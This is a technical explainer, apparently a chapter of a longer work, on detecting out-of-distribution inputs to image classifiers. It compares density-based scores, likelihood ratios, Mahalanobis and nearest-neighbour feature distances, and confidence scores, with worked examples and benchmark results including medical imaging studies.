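A typicality test flags an image if its density is either too high or too low. The score is the absolute difference between the image's log density and the average log density of training images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) compare the average log density of a batch with the training average. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out in-distribution images.

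Using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image batches, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary batches. Shift is harder to detect in small batches than the Gaussian example suggests because the densities of real photographs vary widely, and the densities of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlap.

The test assumes that the images in a batch come from one source and that this source's average log density differs from that of the training data. The second assumption can fail. For a Glow trained on faces, the log densities of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces, and the CIFAR-10 average was even closer to the training average than the average for new face images was. A larger batch would not help in that case. The test also had difficulty with CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with 100 classes,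 flagging only about 20% of batches of 150 images when it used the CIFAR-10 model.

Another repair is to compare two density models. Ren and colleagues train the second one on copies of the training images in which they have replaced a random share of the pixel values, typically 10% to 20%. This should destroy the objects but preserve general properties of the background. The score is

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

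where p₀ is the background model, and a low score suggests an OOD image. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels. For a PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931.

The derivation assumes that object and background are independent, and that the right amount of noise removes the object without affecting the background. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as practice OOD data, so their result relied on a guess about what OOD images look like. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods which train a network on altered images fail on some OOD datasets.

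Complexity correction needs no second network. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed file size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the negative log density in the same units:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

An image gets a high S, and counts as OOD, if a general-purpose compressor encodes it efficiently compared with the trained model. The method assumes that the compressor is a reasonable model of images in general. The table shows AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with its training images as the ID set.

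| Images compared with the training set | Density alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The correction largely solves the problem of simple images but helps less with photographs that resemble the training set. The AUROC in the last row should be close to 0.5, because the test images come from the training distribution. It is 0.618, so part of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 may come from a difference between training images and any new images. With a PixelCNN++, the corrected AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

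### What the likelihood ratio needs

Zhang and Wischik object to describing these ratios as repairs. They argue that the likelihood ratio, p_in(x)/p_out(x), was always the right quantity for deciding whether x came from the training distribution p_in or from some other distribution p_out. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this, since it shows that among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one based on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest cases. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

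In the Gaussian example, let p_out be the distribution with half the spread. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = 1.5\lVert x \rVert^2 - 693$$

This averages +807 for true samples and −318 for the narrower ones, so it ranks them correctly. But it averages +5,307 for samples with twice the spread, so they would look even more normal than the true samples. Plain density would have easily detected these wider samples. The lemma guarantees the best test only against one specified alternative.

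On this view, every density method makes an assumption about p_out. A plain density threshold treats p_out as constant. Ren and colleagues model it with their noisy images, and Serrà and colleagues use a compressor. Zhang and Wischik consider it an open question how to find a p_out that works against many kinds of OOD data.

Li and colleagues agree that the ratio is the relevant quantity, but argue that knowing p(x) alone is not generally enough to determine it. In their example, the ID data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD data from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID data detects the OOD data with an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92 because it assigns lower density to points further to the right, where the OOD data tend to lie.

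They found a similar conflict in real networks. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, with one bell-shaped cluster per class, to the feature vectors of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This is the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance. They then replaced the measured spread of the features, in steps, with an equal spread in every direction. This worsened the fit to ID data, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

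The team also trained normalizing flows of various sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. As the flows fit the faces better, detection first improved and then got worse, so a better model of the training images is not necessarily a better detector. In another test, they tried to detect shifted images using the loss of a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. This worked reasonably well on the nature photographs of iNaturalist but failed badly on close-ups of textures.

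p(x) is difficult to use partly because it captures distinctions the operator may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If it contains as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is on average a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that learns these frequencies will treat an ordinary dog as much more unusual than an ordinary cat. Typicality also depends on which properties are compared. In the Gaussian example, the centre is extremely atypical in its distance from the mean, but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for true samples too.

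The two papers mainly disagree about how much the mathematics helps when nobody can specify p_out. One of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that the choice of p_out matters a great deal. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A hospital with sample images from its next scanner could use them to model p_out, but an operator who doesn't know what will change has to guess.

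### Reconstruction, gradient and diffusion scores

Some detectors test how well a diffusion model restores a damaged image instead of estimating p(x). DDPM-OOD adds noise to the image and has the model remove it, while LMD erases part of the image and has the model fill it in. A large difference between the restored image and the original suggests that the image is OOD. This assumes that the model restores only familiar images well, but in Li and colleagues' tests, the Diffusion Transformer often accurately restored noisy images from a texture collection, although its training set contained none of that collection's images.

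Another group of scores measures how much a density model would have to change to fit the new image. The monitor computes the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's weights, and a large gradient suggests an OOD image. Unlike log p(x) itself, this gradient doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because re-encoding the image adds a term to log p(x) that doesn't involve the weights. Montazeran and Köthe computed such gradients layer by layer for Glow. In most cases, models they stopped early in training detected OOD images at least as well as fully trained ones, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a better density model can be a worse detector. Montazeran and Köthe's illustration of near-perfect separation uses batches of five images, which is an easier task than judging a single image.

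Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use a diffusion model to measure typicality. Such a model estimates the slope s(x) of the log density, meaning the direction and rate of its steepest increase. Their score divides the squared length of the slope by the curvature κ(x), which measures how quickly the slope changes around x:

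$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert s(x) \rVert^2}{\kappa(x)}$$

For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, T is the squared distance from the centre divided by 1,000. It is about 1 for true samples, 0.25 for samples with half the spread and 4 for samples with twice the spread. The typical value of T may be different for real data, so the detector learns the usual range from ID data and flags values outside it.

Barkley and colleagues apply the score to feature vectors from large pretrained networks instead of pixels. The score reached an AUROC of 0.943 on a near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. As the networks grew, however, its results became almost the same as those of a single Gaussian fitted to the same features.

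## Feature-space deviation: how far the image lies from the training data

Feature-space deviation scores measure how far a new image's feature vector lies from those of the training images. They do this by fitting a density model, or something close to one, to the feature vectors inside the classifier instead of to pixels.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out the standard recipe. Developers run all N training images through the network once and record each feature vector h. They average the vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ_c. They then subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from these deviations. Σ describes how widely vectors spread around their class mean in each direction:

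$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

For a new image, the monitor computes the squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$d^2(h) = \min_c \; (h - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h - \mu_c)$$

The inverse of Σ expresses each deviation in units of the usual spread in that direction. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each feature's squared deviation by that feature's variance and adding up the results.

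Suppose a network computes only two features, h₁ and h₂, and has two classes with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The variances are 1 for h₁ and 0.04 for h₂. The logits are 2h₁ and −2h₁, so the classifier head does not use h₂.

| Feature vector | MSP | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 0.9997 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1) | 0.9997 | 25 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.60 | 3.6 |

The vector (2, 1) matches the first class mean in h₁ but differs by 1 in h₂, so its squared distance from that mean is 1²/0.04 = 25. If the features follow a Gaussian, 95% of ordinary images have a squared distance below about 6, so a threshold at that value flags (2, 1) and accepts the other two vectors. A confidence threshold of about 0.85 also accepts 95% of ordinary images, but it flags only (0.1, 0).

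A new scanner that shifts h₂ could produce an image with a feature vector such as (2, 1), which has the same logits as (2, 0.1). The vector (0.1, 0) lies almost on the boundary between the classes, so the network's confidence should be low. But its distance from the class mean is not unusual, since about one in six ordinary images lies at least as far from its own class mean.

### The same number as a density

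The Gaussian log density of a feature vector with D entries is

$$\log p(h \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2} d_c^2(h) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \Sigma - \tfrac{D}{2} \log 2\pi$$

where d_c is the distance to the mean of class c. The last two terms are the same for every image and every class. In the example they add up to −0.23, which gives log densities of −0.35, −12.7 and −2.0 for the three vectors. Flagging a large Mahalanobis distance is therefore the same as flagging a low density under the best-fitting class. The literature files the score under "distance", but it is also a density signal computed on features.

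Some of the objections to pixel densities therefore apply here too. When there are many features, a vector exactly on a class mean is atypical, like the centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, yet it would get the best possible score. The choice of coordinates also matters, though less than for pixels. Rotating or rescaling the features does not change the distance, because Σ changes to match, but a nonlinear change can alter how images rank by distance.

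### Neighbours, backgrounds, residuals and lengths

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance avoids the Gaussian assumption. The monitor stores training vectors and scores a new vector by its distance to the k-th closest of them. Suppose it stores eight vectors: (1, ±0.2) and (3, ±0.2) for one class, and their mirror images for the other. These have the same means and variances as the example. The nearest stored vector is 1.00 away from (2, 0.1), 1.28 from (2, 1) and 0.92 from (0.1, 0), so none of the three stands out. With 10,000 vectors drawn from the same Gaussians, the distances would be roughly 0.01, 0.4 and 0.02, and (2, 1) would stand out clearly. Plain distance ignores how much the training data vary in each direction, so kNN needs many stored vectors to detect deviations in directions where the data vary little.

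Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, d₀², which comes from one Gaussian fitted to all the training vectors regardless of class:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(h) = \min_c d_c^2(h) - d_0^2(h)$$

Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, the relative Mahalanobis score is a log likelihood ratio with the pooled Gaussian as the background model. In the example, the pooled Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and variances 5 and 0.04. The vectors (2, 0.1) and (2, 1) both score −0.8, because h₂ contributes equally to the two distances and cancels. The vector (0.1, 0) scores 3.6. Relative Mahalanobis therefore flags (0.1, 0), as confidence does, but misses (2, 1), which plain Mahalanobis catches.

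The cancellation is useful when there are many features. With 2,048 features, the squared distance of ordinary images has a standard deviation of about 64, so an excess of 25 would be hard to distinguish from the noise. Most of that noise comes from directions in which the classes don't differ, and subtracting d₀² removes it. This should help to detect new classes that resemble the known ones, which is what the method was designed for. It is a doubtful choice for detecting a new scanner, because the scanner's effect may lie mostly in the directions that cancel.

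ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a feature score with the logits. It first finds the principal subspace, the directions in which training vectors vary most, and then measures the residual, the length of the part of h outside that subspace. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the top logit on training data, and uses this as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. The score is the softmax probability of that class. If the principal subspace is the h₁ axis, the residual is the absolute value of h₂. The eight stored vectors give a constant of 20, and the three scores are 0.12, 1.00 and 0.33. The stored vectors score between 0.12 and 0.88, so only (2, 1) stands out.

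Mahalanobis++, which Müller and Hein introduced in 2025, first divides every feature vector by its length. According to Kim and Yoon, this brings the features closer to the Gaussian shape that the method assumes. The division also removes information about length. In the example, (0.1, 0) becomes (1, 0), which is an ordinary direction, while (2, 1) becomes (0.89, 0.45) and still stands out. With the eight stored vectors, the squared distances are 1.4 for (2, 0.1), 131 for (2, 1) and 1.6 for (0.1, 0).

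Kim and Yoon's own detector, MahaVar, uses the distances to all the classes, not just the nearest. An ordinary image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot. For the point (2, 0.1), the two squared distances are 0.25 and 16.25, with a variance of 64. For (0.1, 0), they are 3.6 and 4.4, with a variance of 0.16. MahaVar adds a multiple of this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score. This raised the average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.878 to 0.886, while the variance alone reached only 0.60.

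Kim and Yoon's explanation relies on neural collapse, in which long training tends to draw each class's vectors towards their mean and space the means equally far apart. Spacing 1,000 means equally requires at least 999 dimensions. The transformer ViT-B has only 768, and its AUROC gain was 0.003, compared with 0.012 for each of two networks with over 1,000 dimensions. All three gains are slightly inflated because Kim and Yoon chose the weight of the variance term using validation images from OpenImage-O, also one of the five test collections.

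### Layer, covariance, classes and storage

Most of these scores are computed from the last feature vector before the classifier head. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that earlier layers contain information about simple but very unfamiliar images, such as handwritten digits, that is lost by this layer. They point to GRAM, a 2020 detector that compares feature statistics from shallow to deep layers with those of the training data. It had one of the best mean ranks among 21 detectors, at 6.5. However, GRAM also uses a different kind of statistic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

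The covariance is the hardest part to estimate. For 2,048 features, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, and their deviations from the class mean span at most 1,299 directions. A separate covariance matrix for each class would therefore have zero variance in the remaining directions and could not be inverted. Estimating one shared matrix from all 1.28 million images solves this, but assumes that features vary in the same way within every class. A hospital with fewer scans than features would face the same problem even with a shared matrix.

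Small variances need especially careful estimates because the formula divides by them. If a few odd training images raised the estimated variance of h₂ from 0.04 to 0.25, the squared distance of (2, 1) would fall from 25 to 4, and the monitor would accept it. Replacing Σ with equal variances avoids such errors but makes (0.1, 0) the most distant of the three vectors.

The covariance may matter less in practice than its central place in the method suggests. Kim and Yoon found that once they had normalized the lengths, straight-line distance to the nearest class mean had an average AUROC of 0.874 on ImageNet, compared with 0.878 when they used the covariance. This fits Li and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that evening out the covariance improved detection.

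Treating classes separately matters most for images that fall between classes. The pooled Gaussian gives (0.1, 0) a squared distance of 0.002, which makes it look like the most normal image. But it gives (2, 1) a squared distance of 25.8, slightly more than the class-based version does. An operator who only wants to know whether the scanner has changed may not need class labels.

kNN needs much more storage than the other feature-distance methods. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the class means and covariance take about 25 megabytes, while the full set of training vectors takes about 10 gigabytes. That is still manageable, and Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, ran their experiments on a MacBook with stored vectors for the whole ImageNet training set, computed by a separate encoder. They accepted a prediction if at least N stored vectors lay within a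 set distance of the image's vector, and tuned N to get the largest gain in accuracy on the accepted images.

With four of their six encoders, the best N was 1 for every classifier. With the largest DINOv2 encoder, it ranged from 7 to 60 across classifiers, and was 24 for a ResNet-50 but 60 for the very similar ResNet-101. Such erratic values suggest that accuracy changes little over a wide range of N, in which case tuning N precisely would gain little.

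### Rankings on ImageNet

Kim and Yoon compared the families on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. The table gives averages over the three networks. SSB-hard is near-OOD, while iNaturalist and the textures are far-OOD. The last column covers five OOD collections.

| Score | AUROC, SSB-hard | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, textures | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 66% |
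| Energy | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 70% |
| kNN | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 63% |
| ViM | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 55% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 63% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 47% |

Every feature score detects textures much better than the MSP does, whereas logit scores did badly on them in the previous tests. On SSB-hard, only Mahalanobis++ beats the MSP, and only by 0.01. The original Mahalanobis distance is worse than the MSP on both SSB-hard and iNaturalist, so feature distance doesn't always beat confidence, and the choice of variant matters. The gap between the two variants was even wider for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the average AUROC was 0.67 for Mahalanobis, 0.79 for the MSP and 0.83 for Mahalanobis++.

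A harder test comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, with a third joining them for disputed cases, and they kept the 655 that they could definitely label as something outside ImageNet's classes. For example, ImageNet had labelled a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, as a weasel. Because these images went through the same collection process as the ID images, a detector has few differences in style to exploit. The table gives FPR@95 for four of the eight networks in the main comparison.

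| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| kNN | 91.5% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 73.9% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

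A member of the Mahalanobis family had the lowest FPR@95 on six of the eight networks, and on 24 of 30 in a larger comparison. These counts overstate the family's advantage, because four of the 21 detectors belonged to it and the best detector beat the runner-up by less than 3 percentage points on each of the eight networks, while the sampling error of a single result is about 2 points. The advantage is clearer in AUROC. On EVA02-L, a large transformer, Mahalanobis++ reached 0.84 and energy 0.69, although their FPR@95 differed by only 2 points.

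kNN did worse than the MSP on seven of the eight networks. The original Mahalanobis distance was very unreliable, as the results for DINOv3-7B show. This is a network with 6.7 billion parameters, on which the team trained only a classifier head. Changing from plain Mahalanobis to the relative, length-normalized version reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 93.0% to 64.4%, using the same features.

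Even so, 64.4% was the lowest rate for any of the 30 networks with any of the 21 detectors. On NINCO, an earlier collection whose makers had checked it by hand for ImageNet classes, EVA02-L with its best detector accepted only 16.9% of the images. An image of a tayra probably isn't far from the training data, since its features may lie well within the usual spread of the weasel class.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that a lack of information in the features does not fully explain the problem. They tested eight models that place images and text in a shared feature space, comparing each image with the names of the ImageNet classes and with a list of other names. The average FPR@95 was 13.8% when that list contained the correct labels of the 655 images, but 58.6% when it contained 20 similar-looking categories generated by a language model for each ImageNet class. The features could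 separate most of the new classes, but only if someone knew which names to compare them with, which is the same difficulty as choosing p_out for a likelihood ratio.

### Training recipe and architecture

Krumpl and colleagues' ranking looks quite different. Across their 56 ResNet-50 networks, SCALE, an activation-shaping method that rescales the feature vector before computing the energy, had the best mean rank, 5.2. Several things could explain the disagreement. Their study did not include Mahalanobis++, and plain Mahalanobis does badly on a ResNet-50 in the Fi-ImageNet-1k results too. Half of their OOD categories, such as handwritten digits and synthetic patterns, were also very easy for a person to recognise.

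SCALE also shares ASH's weakness on transformers. In Kim and Yoon's tests, it was among the best detectors on a ResNet-50, but its average AUROC dropped to 0.64 on Swin-B and 0.69 on ViT-B. Mahalanobis++ stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 on all three networks.

Krumpl and colleagues broke down the variance in AUROC by source. The kind of OOD image explained 34%, the training recipe alone 10% and the detector alone 7%. The particular combination of recipe and detector explained another 21%, so a detector's average rank is a fairly poor predictor of how well it will do on a given network.

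Modern training recipes can improve accuracy while making some detection scores much worse. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. A recipe that uses both, along with other techniques, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 80.9%. It also made the feature vectors shorter, with many more entries near zero, which undermines ReAct's cap on large entries. On iNaturalist, the FPR@95 rose from 17% to 89% for ReAct and from 31% to 78% for the maximum logit. Scores based on distances or on feature statistics, including kNN and relative Mahalanobis, were more stable, and a smaller test on four transformers showed the same pattern.

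A more accurate classifier is therefore not necessarily easier to monitor. Averaged over all 21 detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50 and then fell slightly. More varied training data seems to be a safer way to improve both accuracy and detection. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of networks in which only one of each pair had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes. This pretraining lowered the best FPR@95 in every pair, by 4.7 points on average, more than the gap between the two best detectors on any of the eight main networks.

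## When confidence stays high and the model is wrong

A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that the monitored signal does not reflect. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines it for a single image as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. The definition extends to any signal as a wrong prediction on an image that the monitor accepts.

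Whether a failure is silent depends on the signal and its threshold as well as on the model. Among the ten invented mammograms in the first section, the network misclassifies G, H, I and J. A monitor that accepts images with confidence of at least 0.74 catches I and J but misses G and H. One that accepts images with a feature distance of at most 2.4 misses only H.

Good calibration doesn't prevent silent failures. A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. Another model might give all its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.95. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.97 flags all the errors and none of the right answers.

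Bungert and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on skin photographs, chest X-rays, lung scans and microscope images of cells, under shifts such as new clinics and image corruption. None of the scores reliably prevented silent failures. In one example, a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant received images from a clinic outside its training data. Some of the malignant lesions there were smaller, brighter and rounder than those it had trained on. Their feature vectors lay deep among those of benign lesions, and the network misclassified them as benign with high confidence scores.

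In that case the images resembled the wrong class. Other images are clearly unusual but still get high confidence, which can happen because of the geometry of the classifier head.

### The directions that confidence ignores

The head computes the logits from the feature vector h as z = Wh + b, where row w_j of the matrix W contains the weights for class j. If the model predicts class k, the MSP is p_k. Its gradient, the vector that points in the direction in which the MSP rises fastest, is

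$$\nabla_h \, \text{MSP} = p_k \Big( w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j \Big)$$

A small change in the feature vector alters the MSP by roughly the dot product of that change and the MSP's gradient. If the change is perpendicular to the gradient, the MSP stays the same to first order. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call this the orthogonal blind spot. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so at any point 767 of the 768 dimensions are perpendicular to the gradient.

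The formula also shows that the MSP becomes less sensitive to changes in the features as it approaches 1. With two classes, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rows of weights. It is about 25 times smaller at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.5, so a small change in the features barely alters a very confident prediction, even in the direction that most affects the head's output.

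When ViT-B/16 classifies ImageNet, it has 1,000 logits for its 768 features, so its logits can in principle retain everything in the feature vector, unlike the four-logit head in the first section, which is completely unaffected by some directions. The MSP then loses information by reducing the logits to a single number. Shin and Kim note that this loss is only local, because the gradient points in a different direction for each feature vector.

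In a network with three features and logits equal to those features, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at (4, 0, 0) is 0.9647. A small move perpendicular to the MSP's gradient, to (4, 0.1, −0.1), lowers it only to 0.9645, but a larger move in the same direction, to (4, 3, −3), lowers it to 0.73. Moving from (4, 0, 0) to (7, 3, 3) leaves the MSP exactly the same, because this adds 3 to every logit.

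The figure of 767 out of 768 therefore shows that a silent failure is possible, and says nothing about how often one occurs. Real shifts do not move feature vectors in random directions. Nor is the count by itself an argument for feature distance. The Mahalanobis distance is also a single number, so it has 767 perpendicular directions of its own. The two signals differ over longer steps. If the feature vector changes by δ, its squared distance from a class mean μ becomes

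$$d^2(h + \delta) = d^2(h) + 2 (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta + \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

If a step is perpendicular to the gradient, the middle term is zero, but the last term is positive and grows with the square of the step's length. A feature vector that keeps moving in any one direction therefore ends up far from every class mean, while its maximum softmax probability (MSP) can stay constant indefinitely.

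The blind spot explains why confidence doesn't respond to a shift, but not why the prediction is wrong. A shift that changes none of the logits also leaves the predicted class unchanged, so an error needs another cause, such as missing evidence. Suppose a new scanner's noise reduction smooths away a small tumour and slightly changes the texture of the whole image. The head then receives the same inputs as for a healthy scan, and the model classifies the breast as healthy with high confidence. The texture is the only remaining sign of the change, and confidence does not depend on it.

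### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of networks, confidence eventually rises as inputs move far enough from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Many convolutional networks, including the standard ResNets, use it throughout. As long as the same units stay positive, such a network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants.

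Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. After a finite number of crossings, αx enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant for that region. The gap between the two largest logits grows in proportion to α, so the MSP approaches 1. If there are two classes and the gap is 0.1α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. A temperature of 10 only postpones the second value to α = 1,000. The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have the same weights in the final region.

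Feature distance has an advantage here by the same reasoning. Because the head is linear, the logits can grow without limit only if the feature vector does too, and its Mahalanobis distance from every class mean then grows with it. Once the feature vector is large enough, a Mahalanobis monitor flags the input even though the MSP is close to 1. This guarantee doesn't hold for Mahalanobis++, because it divides every feature vector by its length.

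Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image therefore cannot go arbitrarily far in any direction. They tested the construction anyway by multiplying random-noise images by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% still had a confidence above 95% for networks trained on each of four datasets.

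No camera would record such images. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on more realistic images was 0.95 for ordinary test photographs, 0.80 for house numbers and 0.76 for the photographs in CIFAR-100. The theorem shows that confidence isn't guaranteed to fall with distance, but it is weak evidence about how a network will respond to a new scanner or to fog. It also doesn't cover transformers such as ViT-B/16, which don't reduce to weighted sums in this way.

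Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give low confidence to noise images, including noise they had altered to raise the confidence. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the mean confidence on ordinary noise from 0.83 to 0.10 and on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but confidence on CIFAR-100 images remained at 0.76. Scaling the noise could still produce a confidence of 0.999, though the median factor needed rose to 45.

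### Four premises behind feature distance

The argument that feature distance catches shifts that confidence misses has four premises. Each one can be false for a particular network and shift.

| Premise | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|
| The shift changes the feature vectors | Neither confidence nor feature distance responds |
| It changes them in directions that the head ignores | Confidence responds too, so feature distance may add little |
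| Ordinary images vary little in those directions | The shifted vectors stay within the usual spread |
| The distance gives those directions enough weight | Ordinary variation in other directions hides the change |

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) provides some evidence that the premises can hold at the same time. It uses principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much a set of feature vectors varies along them. A few directions accounted for almost all the variation. The others contributed little to classification accuracy, but OOD images and deliberately manipulated ones varied more along them than ordinary images did. The Mahalanobis distance weights deviations in these low-variation directions heavily, as it did for the vector (2, 1) in the previous section, but relative Mahalanobis can cancel their contribution.

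How much ordinary images vary along a feature direction doesn't determine that direction's weight in the head. The head can give a large weight to a direction in which ordinary images hardly differ, and no weight to one in which they differ a lot. If a change of scanner shifts the features along a high-variance direction with no weight, it might not alter the confidence or the Mahalanobis distance by much.

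The scanner experiment by Roschewitz and colleagues fits all four premises, and its feature vectors revealed more than the model's outputs. But it compared batches of exams, and a deviation that is obvious in a batch average may be too small to notice in one image.

All four premises are about whether a feature vector looks unusual, and none implies that the prediction is wrong. Even when they all hold, the network may correctly classify most of the images that a monitor flags.

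### Rulers and annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured both abilities on medical images containing an object that was absent from the training data. The first dataset was photographs of skin lesions, some of which included a ruler, and the network had to tell nevi (moles) from other lesions. The second was breast ultrasound images, some of which had annotations, and the network had to classify them as normal, benign or malignant. Neither the rulers nor the annotations contain information useful for the diagnosis.

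The team trained networks only on images without artefacts and held back a tenth of those images as ordinary test cases. The out-of-distribution cases were the 250 photographs with rulers and the 228 ultrasound images with annotations. This is a covariate shift because the set of diagnoses stays the same.

For each of the 478 OOD images, they also made a counterfactual, a copy without the artefact. They outlined the ruler or annotation by hand, replaced it with pixels from elsewhere in the image and smoothed the edges. They did not use an image generator because it might have introduced a new artefact or changed the correct diagnosis. Any difference between the network's outputs for the two versions is therefore mostly due to the artefact.

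The ruler's presence made some of the network's predictions wrong and corrected others. It could also raise the network's confidence to the level of ordinary images. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that an artefact may resemble an intensity pattern that correlated with a diagnosis in the training data. They also cite the theorem on ReLU networks, but a photograph with a ruler is not far from the training data in the sense the theorem requires, so the first explanation seems more likely.

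They trained two kinds of network five times each and tested 16 detectors. The table gives the average AUROCs of the MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, first for separating images with artefacts from ordinary ones, and then for separating wrong answers from right ones.

| Network and images | MSP, artefacts | Mahalanobis, artefacts | MSP, errors | Mahalanobis, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, skin | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
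| VGG16, skin | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| ResNet18, ultrasound | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| VGG16, ultrasound | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

For the ResNet18 on skin images, the MSP was no better than guessing at detecting rulers. All nine confidence scores that needed no tuning on OOD images, including energy and an ensemble, had AUROCs between 0.485 and 0.499. ODIN, ReAct and DICE did better, with a maximum of 0.685, but Anthony and Kamnitsas had tuned these methods' settings on OOD data, which an operator usually cannot do.

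The Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting artefacts and worse at detecting errors. On skin images with the ResNet18, the gap for errors was 1.9 points, which is too small to mean much with about 390 test images. On ultrasound, the gap was 13.6 points, and the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. A monitor that reliably detects annotations can therefore be almost useless for detecting wrong diagnoses.

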